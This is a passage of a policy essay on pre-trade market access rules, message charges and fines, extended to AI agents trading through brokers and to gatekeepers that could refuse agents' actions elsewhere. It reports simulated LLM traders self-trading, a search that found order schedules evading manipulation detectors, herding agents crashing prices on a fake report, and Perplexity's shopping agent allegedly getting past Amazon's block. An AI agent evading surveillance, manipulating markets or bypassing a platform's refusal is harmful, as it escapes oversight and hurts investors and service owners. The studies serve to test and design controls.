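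### The naked access ban and the cost of trading

*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, by Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, is the main study of the rule, but it covers only the requirement to check credit and capital limits. The TRADE reported that brokers had to start most of the checks on share orders on 14 July 2011, but the SEC gave them until 30 November to start the credit and capital checks because some brokers needed more time. The study compares the two months before the November date with the two months after it, for 120 US stocks divided equally among large, medium and small companies.

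The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* gives the full results. Adjusted for share prices and volatility, the number of quotes fell by about 24 percent and the number of trades by about 15 percent. The effective spread fell by 0.004 percent of the share price, or about 40 cents on $10,000 of shares. That is roughly 6 percent of the average spread, which was 0.067 percent of the share price.

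Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the extra check made trading cheaper because it delays orders. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $20.01 when good news arrives. A very fast trader can buy at $20.01 before the market maker raises the price, and market makers set wider spreads to cover such losses. If a credit check delays the fast trader's order, the market maker has a better chance to raise the price in time.

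The timing data fit this explanation. The share of trades that hit a new quote about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points. Market makers also changed or withdrew slightly more of their Nasdaq quotes within a millisecond of a trade on another exchange. Competition forced them to pass all of the benefit on to the people trading with them.

Markets might have been calmer that winter, so the researchers repeated the calculation for the same months a year later and found no effect. They also compared the 80 medium and small US stocks with similarly sized Canadian stocks that did not trade in the United States. Spreads, measured more roughly from daily prices, fell by 0.26 percentage points in the United States and 0.09 in Canada. Some of the improvement was therefore probably unrelated to the rule, but most of it was specific to the US stocks.

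The study is good evidence that the credit checks did not damage liquidity, but it did not count errors, so it can't show whether the checks prevented them. It also found no improvement in price impact around 14 July, when brokers had to begin rejecting share orders with mistaken prices and sizes. The benefit in November seems to have been a side effect of slowing some traders down. An exchange can seek the same effect without any checks, as the US exchange IEX does by delaying communications with its traders.

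Supporters of tighter rules have drawn a broader conclusion. *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), a blog post by the brokerage Themis Trading, took an early draft of the study as proof that excessive quoting harms markets. That draft put the fall in effective spreads at 9.6 percent, well above the later estimate. Quoting and spreads both fell after November 2011, but that alone cannot show that less quoting made trading cheaper. Other countries have tested that idea more directly.

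### Charging for messages

In 2012 Canada, Italy and Norway each began to charge for messages, meaning new orders, changes and cancellations. A charge leaves a firm free to send as many messages as it will pay for, so it works differently from a check that rejects orders. The three charges also differed from one another:

| Market | Start in 2012 | What traders pay for | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
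| Canada | 1 April | All messages | A share of the regulator's costs |
| Italy | 2 April | Orders beyond 100 per trade, counted daily | €0.01 to €0.025 each, up to €1,000 a day per firm |
| Norway | 1 September | Orders beyond 70 per trade, counted monthly, with exemptions for orders that help other traders | 0.05 kroner each |

Canada's charge fell mainly on high-frequency market makers, and trading became more expensive. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012) found that trades, quotes and cancellations dropped by 30 percent and spreads rose by 13 percent (9 percent in a version dated November 2013). Institutions' costs rose by almost 29 percent on orders that traded immediately against standing offers.

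The two versions report different results for ordinary investors. The first finds that the effective spreads they paid rose 9 percent, while the second finds no change in what they paid on market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) confirms that high-frequency traders cut back, but estimates a smaller drop in their messages, about 20 percent.

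Italy's stock exchange introduced its charge on high order-to-trade ratios at the request of the national regulator, which thought that sudden cancellations gave a false picture of how much was on offer. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from five other eurozone countries in the two months before and the two months after the change. Spreads stayed the same, but depth fell by about 20 percent at the best prices and 30 percent across the best five, and price impact rose by around 45 percent. Depth also fell when they included rival trading venues, so the missing orders had not simply moved elsewhere.

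The Italian charge was small and applied to few firms. Friederich and Payne describe the regulator's research, which found that only seven exchange members had averaged more than 100 orders per trade. Those members cut back so sharply that the charge then raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms worried less about €1,000 a day than about what the regulator might do next if they ignored the charge.

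*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility in Italy. This conflicts with Friederich and Payne less than it seems to, because both studies found that spreads hardly changed. Friederich and Payne used much more detailed data than Capelle-Blancard's daily prices, volumes and spreads, and found that depth and price impact worsened. A fund selling a large block would have noticed the change, though a trader buying a few shares might not have.

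Norway's exchange tried to spare market makers by not counting orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that offered a better price or a larger quantity. A market maker who moves both its buying and selling prices up or down by the same amount improves one of them, so only half of those changes count. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compared stocks that had attracted more than 50 orders per trade on at least one day early in 2012 with stocks that never had. It found liquidity largely unaffected and attributes this to the exemptions.

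In Norway, the average number of orders per trade fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 16.7 a year later, but it had already reached 17.3 before the charge took effect. The fall was clearer among the largest companies, from 27.8 in spring to 20.3 in autumn. *Oslo Børs To Cut Opening Hours In Bid To Increase Volumes* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that the exchange had also decided to close an hour earlier from August, to concentrate trading and improve the order book. Shorter hours could have hidden some harm caused by the charge. Comparing two groups of stocks on the same exchange helps only if the new hours affected both equally.

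Evidence on Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act is thinner. Martin Haferkorn of Goethe University Frankfurt found that share prices of large German companies differed more between two venues after the law, according to a summary of *High-Frequency Trading and Its Role in Fragmented Markets*. High-speed traders normally close such gaps by buying on the cheaper venue and selling on the more expensive one. It is hard to tell which part of the law was responsible because its requirements were phased in over several months. Deutsche Börse's *Balancing regulatory requirements* lists licences from November 2013, limits on orders per trade and charges for excessive use from December, and labels on algorithmic orders from April 2014.

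These studies contradict Themis Trading's conclusion. Quoting fell in the United States, Canada and Italy, but liquidity improved only in the United States. A likely reason is that the US credit checks mostly slowed traders who were trading against outdated prices, while the Canadian and Italian charges fell on the firms that were offering prices. This gives regulators a reason to set message limits like the one in RTS 6 well above what a busy market maker needs. None of these studies measured whether the charges reduced errors or manipulation.

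### Fines under the rule

The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges all bring cases under the rule, and the results are scattered through settlements with individual firms, so it is easier to total the fines than to count the cases. Firms paid about $80 million in fines in the rule's first ten years, according to *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021). That averages $8 million a year for the whole industry. Knight Capital's $12 million penalty in 2013 made up about 15 percent of the total.

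These sums are small for the firms involved. Knight's penalty was under 1 percent of its 2011 revenue of about $1.4 billion, and less than 3 percent of what the error cost it. In the UK, the two fines on Citigroup's London firm in 2024 came to £61.6 million, or about $78 million, nearly as much as the US total for ten years. They equaled about nine hours of revenue for the whole Citigroup group, which took in about $78 billion in 2023.

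When a firm's own program fails, the trading loss is usually a much stronger reason for care than a fine. Fines matter more when a broker's customer causes the trouble or when other investors bear the losses. An average of $8 million a year in fines does not look like much of a deterrent in those cases. But the total could also be low because most brokers comply and regulators find few violations, and the total alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

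Bashur and Eckert, lawyers at WilmerHale, object more to how regulators have used fines than to their size. They argue that the SEC issued too little formal guidance on a flexible rule, and that brokers had to infer its expectations from other firms' settlements and from informal conversations during investigations. They call this "regulation by enforcement". SEC staff did publish answers to common questions in 2014. But "reasonably designed" is a vague standard for choosing a numerical limit, and a small broker may learn very little from a large bank's settlement about where to set its own.

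### Weaknesses that keep returning

Firms have repeatedly failed to control the combined total of many orders. This failure hurt Knight in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, and FINRA's 2026 list of examiners' findings still includes it.

FINRA's examiners have found firms with no reasonable pre-trade limits on some markets, including bond markets, and firms that could not show why they had chosen their limits. FINRA advises brokers to test whether a hard block triggers when an order crosses its threshold.

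In Europe, ESMA's 2024 review also found that most firms had controls but that their quality was uneven, and the FCA and the PRA found much the same inside Citigroup. Access rules seem to be better at getting firms to install checks than at getting them to set sensible limits and keep those limits up to date.

FINRA's list of findings does not show how many firms its examiners visited or what share of them had each problem, so the same weakness could appear every year because most firms have it or because examiners keep finding a few that do. Examiners may also look harder at firms they already distrust. Regulators could fix this by examining a random sample of firms each year and publishing the failure rates.

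### What the checks cost

Brokers pay for software, data, staff and the annual review, and the checks delay their customers' orders. When the rule was new, some traders thought the delay would be the larger problem. Adam Afshar, who ran the automated trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, warned of "a two-tier market", with brokers trading fast and their customers more slowly, Markets Media reported. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the credit checks did slow orders and push some strategies out of the market, which supports part of his warning. But the delay also lowered trading costs overall, so the wider harm Afshar feared did not appear in their data. They did not test whether brokers' own desks gained at their customers' expense.

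Unclear standards add to the cost of controls. Bashur and Eckert point out that brokers have had to adjust their systems to regulators' changing and sometimes conflicting expectations. A firm that cannot tell how much control is enough may buy checks it does not need, or tighten its limits until they block good orders.

Suppose the rule costs all brokers together $100 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. To pay for itself over ten years, it would have to prevent $1 billion in losses, or slightly more than two losses the size of Knight's. This calculation overstates the benefit to society, because much of the $460 million that Knight's shareholders lost went to whoever was on the other side of the trades. Everyone else is harmed by distorted prices, the disruption when a large broker nearly fails, and the chance that the trouble spreads to other firms. Preventing even one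 crisis of that kind could be worth far more than $1 billion, but nobody can estimate the probability of such a crisis from the records.

### How much credit the rules can take

The rule came amid several other reforms. From December 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes, offers at absurd prices that market makers posted when they had to quote but did not want to trade. WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes* notes that these had contributed to the flash crash. Single-stock circuit breakers were already being tested by then. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed the limit up-limit down price bands, and the SEC issued its order on the plan on 31 May 2012 (SEC, 2012).

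These reforms make the SEC's prediction almost impossible to test. If exchanges cancelled fewer trades after 2012, the cause could be price checks at brokers, price bands that prevent trades far from the current price, or the removal of stub quotes, which left fewer absurd offers for a mistaken order to hit. Firms were also improving their engineering, and Knight's loss, 38 times its fine, gave them a strong reason to.

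Large failures are also too rare for simple counts to show much about whether the rule worked. Suppose that without the rule, a failure on Knight's scale would happen once every five years on average, independently of earlier ones. The chance of a decade without one would then be about 14 percent. If the rule halved the rate, that chance would rise to only 37 percent. Such a decade would therefore be less than three times as likely with a rule that halved the rate as with one that did nothing. The United States did not get such a decade, since Knight failed little more than a year after the rule took effect.

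Defenders of the rule can say that Knight's failure shows what happens without proper checks, since the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule. Critics can answer that a rule has to be judged by what firms do under it, and that Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate five months earlier. The critics have the stronger argument about whether the rule worked. The failure is still good evidence for the checks themselves, because a working limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

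Citigroup's basket gives more direct evidence, because the firm's records show what each check did. Hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value before any of it could trade, and other checks suspended most of the rest. Without these checks, the sale would have been far larger. It is less certain that regulation was responsible for them, since a bank has its own reasons to prevent an accidental sale of $444 billion of shares. The same doubt applies to US futures markets, where even a critic of the CFTC's 2020 principles thought that exchanges already met them.

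Naked access, in which brokers let customers trade without pre-trade checks, had been spreading before the SEC made those checks compulsory for every broker. A broker that skips them now breaks the law and can no longer openly win customers by offering to leave them out. The strongest claim for the US rule is that it caused most of this change without measurably harming liquidity. The rule deserves much less credit for the absence of another flash crash, since checks on individual orders would probably not have prevented one anyway.

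People also disagree because they are judging different things, often depending on where they work. In Craig (2016), *Checking the Unchecked*, an executive at the trading software company Fidessa credits the rule with a set of controls that made the financial system stronger. Bashur and Eckert, whose law firm advises brokers facing investigations, say the rule's demands have been unclear for a decade. Both can be right, because a rule can make markets safer while leaving the firms that follow it unsure of what it requires.

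A regulator starting again could learn more by requiring firms to report, using the same definitions, every order that a hard block stopped and every error that got through. It could then judge the checks without waiting for a disaster. It could also introduce the rule for a randomly chosen half of firms six months before the rest. Circuit breakers and better engineering would affect both halves alike, so any difference in small errors, which are common enough to compare, would probably be due to the rule. The SEC staggered its own rule in 2011, but by type of check, so every broker faced the same dates and there was no comparison group.

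## AI agents that trade through a broker

In late May 2026 the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that can trade shares for them. The agents' orders go through a broker-dealer, so this is the first live test of how access rules written for trading algorithms work on AI agents.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

The customer connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside data and services. The customer then puts a set amount of money in a separate account for the agent. The Information reported that the agent can analyse the customer's other Robinhood accounts but trades with the money in its own. An agent given $2,000 therefore cannot risk the customer's retirement savings. This limit on losses may not always hold for options, which Robinhood soon added, because some complex options strategies can lose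 more than the customer invested.

Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn approvals off. An approval works like a soft block. Customers can think about each proposal if they get two a week, but at 50 a day they will probably start clicking through them, as Citigroup's traders did with their warnings. Robinhood also plans to let agents research and trade continuously, which would make it impractical to approve every trade.

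A customer can also disconnect an agent, though Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can be hard to stop in real time. After disconnecting the agent, the customer should still check for orders it left outstanding.

Robinhood's terms put the risk of using an outside agent on the customer. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. Customers have to watch the account and make sure the agent works as they intended.

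Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, equal to about 0.25% of the company's 27.7 million customers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports more than 150,000 by September. These numbers probably overstate the amount of trading, because in July some customers were using the accounts mainly for research, and others were testing agents against each other or against their own results.

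### What the market access rule already covers

Rule 15c3-5 covers an agent's orders like any others. If an agent misreads 300 shares as 300,000, its order is subject to the same size check as an order with a typing error, and the broker cannot leave that check to the agent.

Robinhood's terms do not change this. They can determine whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but US securities law voids any agreement to waive compliance with its rules.

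How a retail broker routes an order affects whether the market access rule applies and who must run the checks it requires. Robinhood sends customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges. If a trading firm passes an order to an exchange under its own identifier, that firm must run the checks, and it may not know that the order came from an agent. If the firm fills the order itself, the order never reaches an exchange or an alternative trading system, so the rule does not cover the trade, although the broker's other duties still apply.

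### Supervision, advice and intent

The market access rule does not require a broker to examine a customer's program or an AI company to test its agent for trading. European firms must test the algorithms they use, and India requires brokers to register many retail programs with an exchange, but an American who connects an agent to a brokerage account has no duty to test or register it. The separate account limits what the customer can lose if the agent trades badly, but does little to protect other investors if many agents fail together.

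It is also unclear whose advice the customer is following. Anyone paid to choose shares for clients generally has to register as an investment adviser. An AI company whose agent chooses shares might be doing the same, or might only be selling software. Robinhood has a good argument that it does not recommend an agent the customer brings from elsewhere. The argument is weaker for the ready-made agents it now offers, which let the customer pick a model and start trading within the app.

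Manipulation is even harder to address, because US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before it trades. Investigators could show Sarao's intent from emails in which he asked for a function that would cancel orders this way. But a customer might tell an agent only to make money, and the agent might start placing and cancelling large orders because this moves the price. The customer would not have planned this, and the law does not treat software as a person with intentions of its own.

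Prosecutors might still show that the customer noticed the pattern and let it continue. The agent's instructions and activity logs could then be evidence of intent, as Sarao's emails were, if someone kept them. A broker can suspend an account because of its pattern of orders without first establishing intent, and leave investigators to work out who is to blame.

### Regulators' positions

On 23 June, seven members of the House of Representatives sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about agent trading (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had approved the launch or given any broker formal guidance, and whether it required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. They requested answers by 31 July.

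The market access rule already requires brokers to block oversized orders before they reach an exchange, which resolves part of the question about limits but not the questions about developers. The members asked whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. That may depend on whether the SEC can treat some developers as advisers under existing law.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report came out in December 2025, before Robinhood's launch, and its advice on agents mainly covered those that brokers use themselves. FINRA warned that agents might act without a person's approval or exceed their authority, and that their reasoning could be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking and restricting agents' actions.

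British regulators have been more explicit about developers. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page setting out its expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a company cannot avoid needing a licence by calling itself a technology provider. If its agent gives financial advice or provides payment services, the company may need the FCA's authorisation.

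A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the AI they use, including systems they buy. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who bring their own agents. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A broker could meet these expectations without judging whether the agent trades well.

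Many customers may not realise how little protection they have. About nine million UK adults ask AI apps financial questions, but only around two in five of them correctly identify what protection they have, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*.

### Testing order checks on AI traders

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) tested pre-trade checks on language models in a simulated market. The study ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, each covering 12 minutes of trading. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, then replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. In half the sessions, its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

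The simulator raised an alert if a model's orders resembled spoofing or if the model traded with itself. All the alerts were for self-trading in the market-making task. With no checks, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without the reminder and 2 of 30 with it. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions. The models had simply placed new orders that crossed their own earlier ones, but in a real market such trades can give a false impression of activity.

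A check that rejects such orders eliminated the alerts. The full set of checks also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15 percent. Of the 89 orders the checks rejected, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels the model could occupy, and only 16 would have traded against the model's own orders. A broker worried only about self-trading could probably leave out the limit on price levels and still block self-trading, with a much smaller reduction in completed trading.

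The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without measurably reducing its trading. It made Haiku trade less, with no detectable benefit. A broker therefore cannot assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another. A check on orders does not depend on the model following instructions.

Nandi and colleagues also tested manipulation with a script that placed six 10-lot orders at the same price. A check that would have rejected one 60-lot order let all six through. A cap on the total size of outstanding orders fixed this and turned the script's average profit into a loss.

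A computer search then found schedules of split orders that raised no alerts. In a test with no pre-trade checks, one such schedule gained about 81 percent as much from moving the price as the obvious script did. A detector trained on similar schedules caught all 2,400 sessions that used them, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker. Sonnet refused all 240 times the researchers asked it to design evasive orders, but this offers limited protection because an ordinary search program had already found such orders.

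The study also shows how a clean surveillance record can mislead. Suppose a broker's check caps a trader's outstanding orders at twice the quantity normally on offer, and its surveillance raises an alert at three times that quantity. The alert cannot go off while the check is working, so a regulator who sees no alerts learns that the check is on, but not whether the agent would behave well without it.

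These results come from two models made by the same company, in a much simpler market than a real one. They are good evidence about gaps in particular checks, but they cannot show how often agents on real brokerage accounts break the rules.

### When many agents sell at once

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 trading agents from academic papers and found that none of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. One popular design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to make a decision. RTS 6 requires European firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds.

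Seven of the 15 designs have public code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. Wang and Saxena conclude that the designs fall below the standard already set for conventional algorithms. That conclusion is a little harsh, because the American rule puts the duty on the broker, and none of the seven releases can send an order to a market by itself. But anyone who connects one to a brokerage account may be protected only by the broker's checks.

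To estimate the harm that missing controls might cause, Wang and Saxena first gave three language models 300 shares in a company and an unsourced report that it was under SEC investigation. One model sold in 77 percent of cases and the other two sold every time. They sold all or nearly all of the shares.

The researchers then simulated a market for a share worth $100, with agents that bought and sold as often as the real models had. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. With no agents in the market, the fake report lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With 200 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the price fell by at least 5 percent in 92 percent of runs. With 300 agents, it fell that far in every run.

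The usual pre-trade checks would be unlikely to stop these sales. Each order is worth about $30,000 and is priced close to the market. The customer owns the shares, so the sale needs no credit, and has not sent the same order before. But 400 such orders add up to $12 million of selling within about four minutes. If ten brokers handle 40 of the customers each, each broker sees only $1.2 million of it. Even a broker that handles all 400 could miss the problem, because Rule 15c3-5 requires a credit limit for each customer but not a limit on their combined sales.

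The exchanges' price bands did not help much either. Under the limit up-limit down rule, trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. In the simulation, the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so that average fell along with the price. The fake report triggered no pause in any of 300 runs.

The table shows the average deepest price fall, in percent, with 400 of the DeepSeek-based agents. In the last two columns, an outside trader sells a large block of shares and there is no fake report.

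| Market | Fake report | Outside sale of 120,000 shares | Outside sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Agents, exchange price bands | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Agents, individual loss and position limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Agents, automatic freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent, but does not make it sell. When the researchers instead used stop-loss orders, which sell automatically at a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

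The freeze also interrupts normal trading. With 400 agents and no shock, the DeepSeek-based agents triggered it 0.6 times an hour and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times, because their own trades moved the price.

The simulation may make the freeze look safer than it is. It always includes traders who know the share is worth $100 and buy below that price. In a real market nobody knows the correct price, and the frozen agents might include many of the buyers.

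The size of the danger is also uncertain. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the fake report in 13 percent of runs, and 600 did so in 97 percent. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is only about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same share and react as one model did. Customers who leave trade approvals on would also respond at different times or refuse to sell. The experiment provides strong evidence that checks on single accounts can miss this kind of crash, but little evidence about how likely one is.

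### Stopping agents across a whole market

Bank of England officials have begun to consider controls that would cover many firms' agents at once. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. Breeden suggested research into whether regulators need a way to restrict or halt trading across the whole market if malfunctioning AI caused a crash. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything agents do.

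The Bank is studying the problem through Project Logos, with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The researchers use language-model agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market to learn which features of the agents' design cause herding, where many traders do the same thing at once.

The right controls depend on why agents herd. If the main cause is that they use the same model, regulators could discourage brokers from steering every customer to one supplier. If timing matters more, small random delays might help. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that both matter. The largest crash deepened to 17.3 percent when 400 agents all followed DeepSeek's model, and still deepened to 12.8 percent when they followed a mix of three models.

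In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the committee said that agents could cause trouble together even if each one worked as intended (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). It judged that the most important parts of the financial system still made limited use of agents, and it wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained more authority.

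In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October, 46 percent of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. So there is still time to design a market-wide stop before agents do much of the trading. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, which is a reason not to wait long.

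Unlike a circuit breaker, a stop that applied only to agents would let other investors keep trading, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents make their orders easy to label. Orders from an agent that operates an ordinary account through a website would be much harder to identify.

Regulators could start by requiring each broker to add up the orders from its agent accounts in each share and hold new orders when the total passes a limit. A broker already has the information to do this for accounts like Robinhood's. Its total would still miss orders that agents place through other brokers, so exchanges would need to receive the labels and add up agent orders across the whole market.

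## Finding access points outside financial markets

An agent that trades shares needs a broker, so regulators already have a firm to hold responsible for its orders. An agent that books a hotel room, edits a customer's records or sends 500 emails may never deal with a licensed firm. To regulate such agents the same way, regulators would have to find firms that can block an agent's actions about as reliably as a broker can block an order.

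Writers who compare AI with algorithmic trading have mostly meant AI that trades. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, reviewed ways to prevent crashes in which traders' programs all sell at once because they rely on the same model. One was Albert Kyle's proposal that a trader would state a quantity and a maximum speed, and the exchange would spread the purchase over the day. Frazier thought that preventing such crashes might be a starting point for AI legislation in Congress, but the remedies were for financial markets. Kyle's proposal depends on an exchange's power to dictate the form of every order, and nobody has that power over what agents do on the web.

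*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses algorithmic trading firms as one case study in a more general theory of how institutions adapt to AI agents, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. In this theory, the rules inside and around firms evolve together and can keep agents' behaviour in line with wider aims. A regulator designing access controls has the narrower problem of deciding which firm should refuse which action. The nearest precedent is Zittrain's finding that Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability fit many internet disputes.

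### What made markets controllable

A share order has no effect until a venue accepts it. Access controls can work outside financial markets only if the agent similarly needs something that a provider can withhold and that the agent cannot easily get elsewhere. A bank transfer meets this test because the money does not move until the bank moves it, but a public web page does not because the agent has the information as soon as the page loads.

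Exchange members are also few, and all of them hold licences. Both facts help a regulator, but neither is essential. The regulator does need an identifiable firm that it can penalise, and a large retailer or email company qualifies even without a financial licence. A licence lets the regulator impose a heavier penalty and set conditions in advance. With fewer firms, it can examine each more often and hold them all to the same minimum standard, so that an agent refused by one firm cannot find a more lenient one.

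A provider has more reason to be careful if it bears some of the losses, as brokers do. This incentive helps but isn't enough, since naked access spread despite it. Legislators could also impose a duty on a firm that loses nothing when an agent misbehaves, though they would have to rely more on inspections and fines.

A computer can also check orders against limits because every order specifies a security, a price and a quantity. A provider that handles free text can still count messages and check who is sending them, but it will struggle to recognise a single harmful message, much as a broker cannot recognise spoofing from a single order.

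Records that an outsider can inspect are essential. Without them, a provider could leave its checks switched off and nobody would find out until something went wrong. Where there is no specialist regulator, a court can demand the records, but usually only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

### Five candidates

Payment networks come closest to the trading model. Each payment has an amount, a recipient and a time, and a card issuer or bank can decline one payment without closing the account. Suppose a faulty agent orders a $40 box of printer paper every minute. Each purchase would look normal, but the agent would spend $19,200 over an eight-hour night. A daily limit of $200 would stop it after five boxes. Payment firms also meet most of Kraakman's conditions, since they can refuse payments reliably and at little cost. Their existing incentives to stop a faulty agent may be weaker than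 they look, because a bank that refunds stolen money might not refund a purchase by an agent that the customer chose to use.

Banks and public services also offer programming interfaces, through which outside software can request data or submit instructions in a fixed format. The bank gives each program its own key and decides what the key allows. A key might let a budgeting agent read balances but not move money, and the bank can cancel it without disturbing other customers. India's brokers already control retail trading programs in much this way. However, an agent with the customer's password can avoid the interface by logging in through the ordinary website. Checking a request's format also does little to show that its contents are true. A tax office's computer can reject a form with a missing figure but may still accept an invented one.

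Large platforms control who can log in, post, sell or buy, and they keep detailed records. They can suspend an account or refuse a single purchase. Their main difficulty is recognizing agents, because an agent working in a customer's account can look just like the customer unless it carries identification. A platform may also compete with the agent's maker, which gives it a reason to refuse harmless agents.

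An email provider can limit how many messages an account sends and close accounts that exceed the limit. Judging the content of a message is much harder, because the same words, such as "Please pay the attached invoice", can be an honest request or an attempted fraud. Some messaging services encrypt messages so that even the provider cannot read them. A sender refused by one email provider can try another or set up its own mail server.

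Ordinary websites are the weakest candidate. Many rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the automated visitors the owner wants to keep out. When Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its list, EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* noted that the request was not legally binding and that the programs could ignore it. Site owners also disagree about which bots to exclude. More than 35 percent of leading websites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, but Walmart and eBay had not followed Amazon in blocking AI bots. A law that made every site owner responsible for visiting agents would apply to bakeries and football clubs that cannot check them, so it would fail Kraakman's test of reasonable cost.

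The table compares the five.

| Access point | Resemblance to a broker | Case for making the provider liable | Harm it could prevent | Harm it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment networks | Close | Strong for limits on spending | Runaway purchases; payments to banned recipients | Deleted files and other harm that needs no payment; a small payment to a new fraudster |
| Interfaces of banks and public services | Close | Strong for limits on what each program may do | Transfers an agent has no permission to make; bulk copying of records | False claims in the correct format; agents that use the website instead |
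| Accounts on large platforms | Partial | Moderate, because agents are hard to recognise and the platform may be a rival | Mass posting or buying on that platform | The same conduct elsewhere; agents that pass for the customer |
| Email and messaging | Partial | Limited to volume and the sender's identity | Bulk sending from one account | One convincing fraudulent message; mail from the sender's own server |
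| Ordinary websites | Poor | Weak, because most owners are small | Some overloading of the site | Copying by agents that ignore a refusal; later use of the information |

The companies that supply an agent's language model or rent out the computers it runs on are further candidates upstream.

A regulator could start with payments and programming interfaces, where a provider can refuse a single action on simple grounds without disrupting the customer's other business. None of the five access points would reliably stop an agent that breaks into a poorly secured computer, because it bypasses them. They could therefore best prevent damaging accidents and crude abuse by agents that use normal services.

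### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The first real test in American courts of who may refuse an agent has involved platform accounts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the user's own browser handles all communication with Amazon.

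The two companies had already argued about agents. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, but then changed course. In its complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. Perplexity also declined to label the Assistant's requests so that Amazon could recognise and block them.

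Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Amazon argued that Perplexity was an intruder because Amazon had told it to keep out. Amazon added in its complaint that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers.

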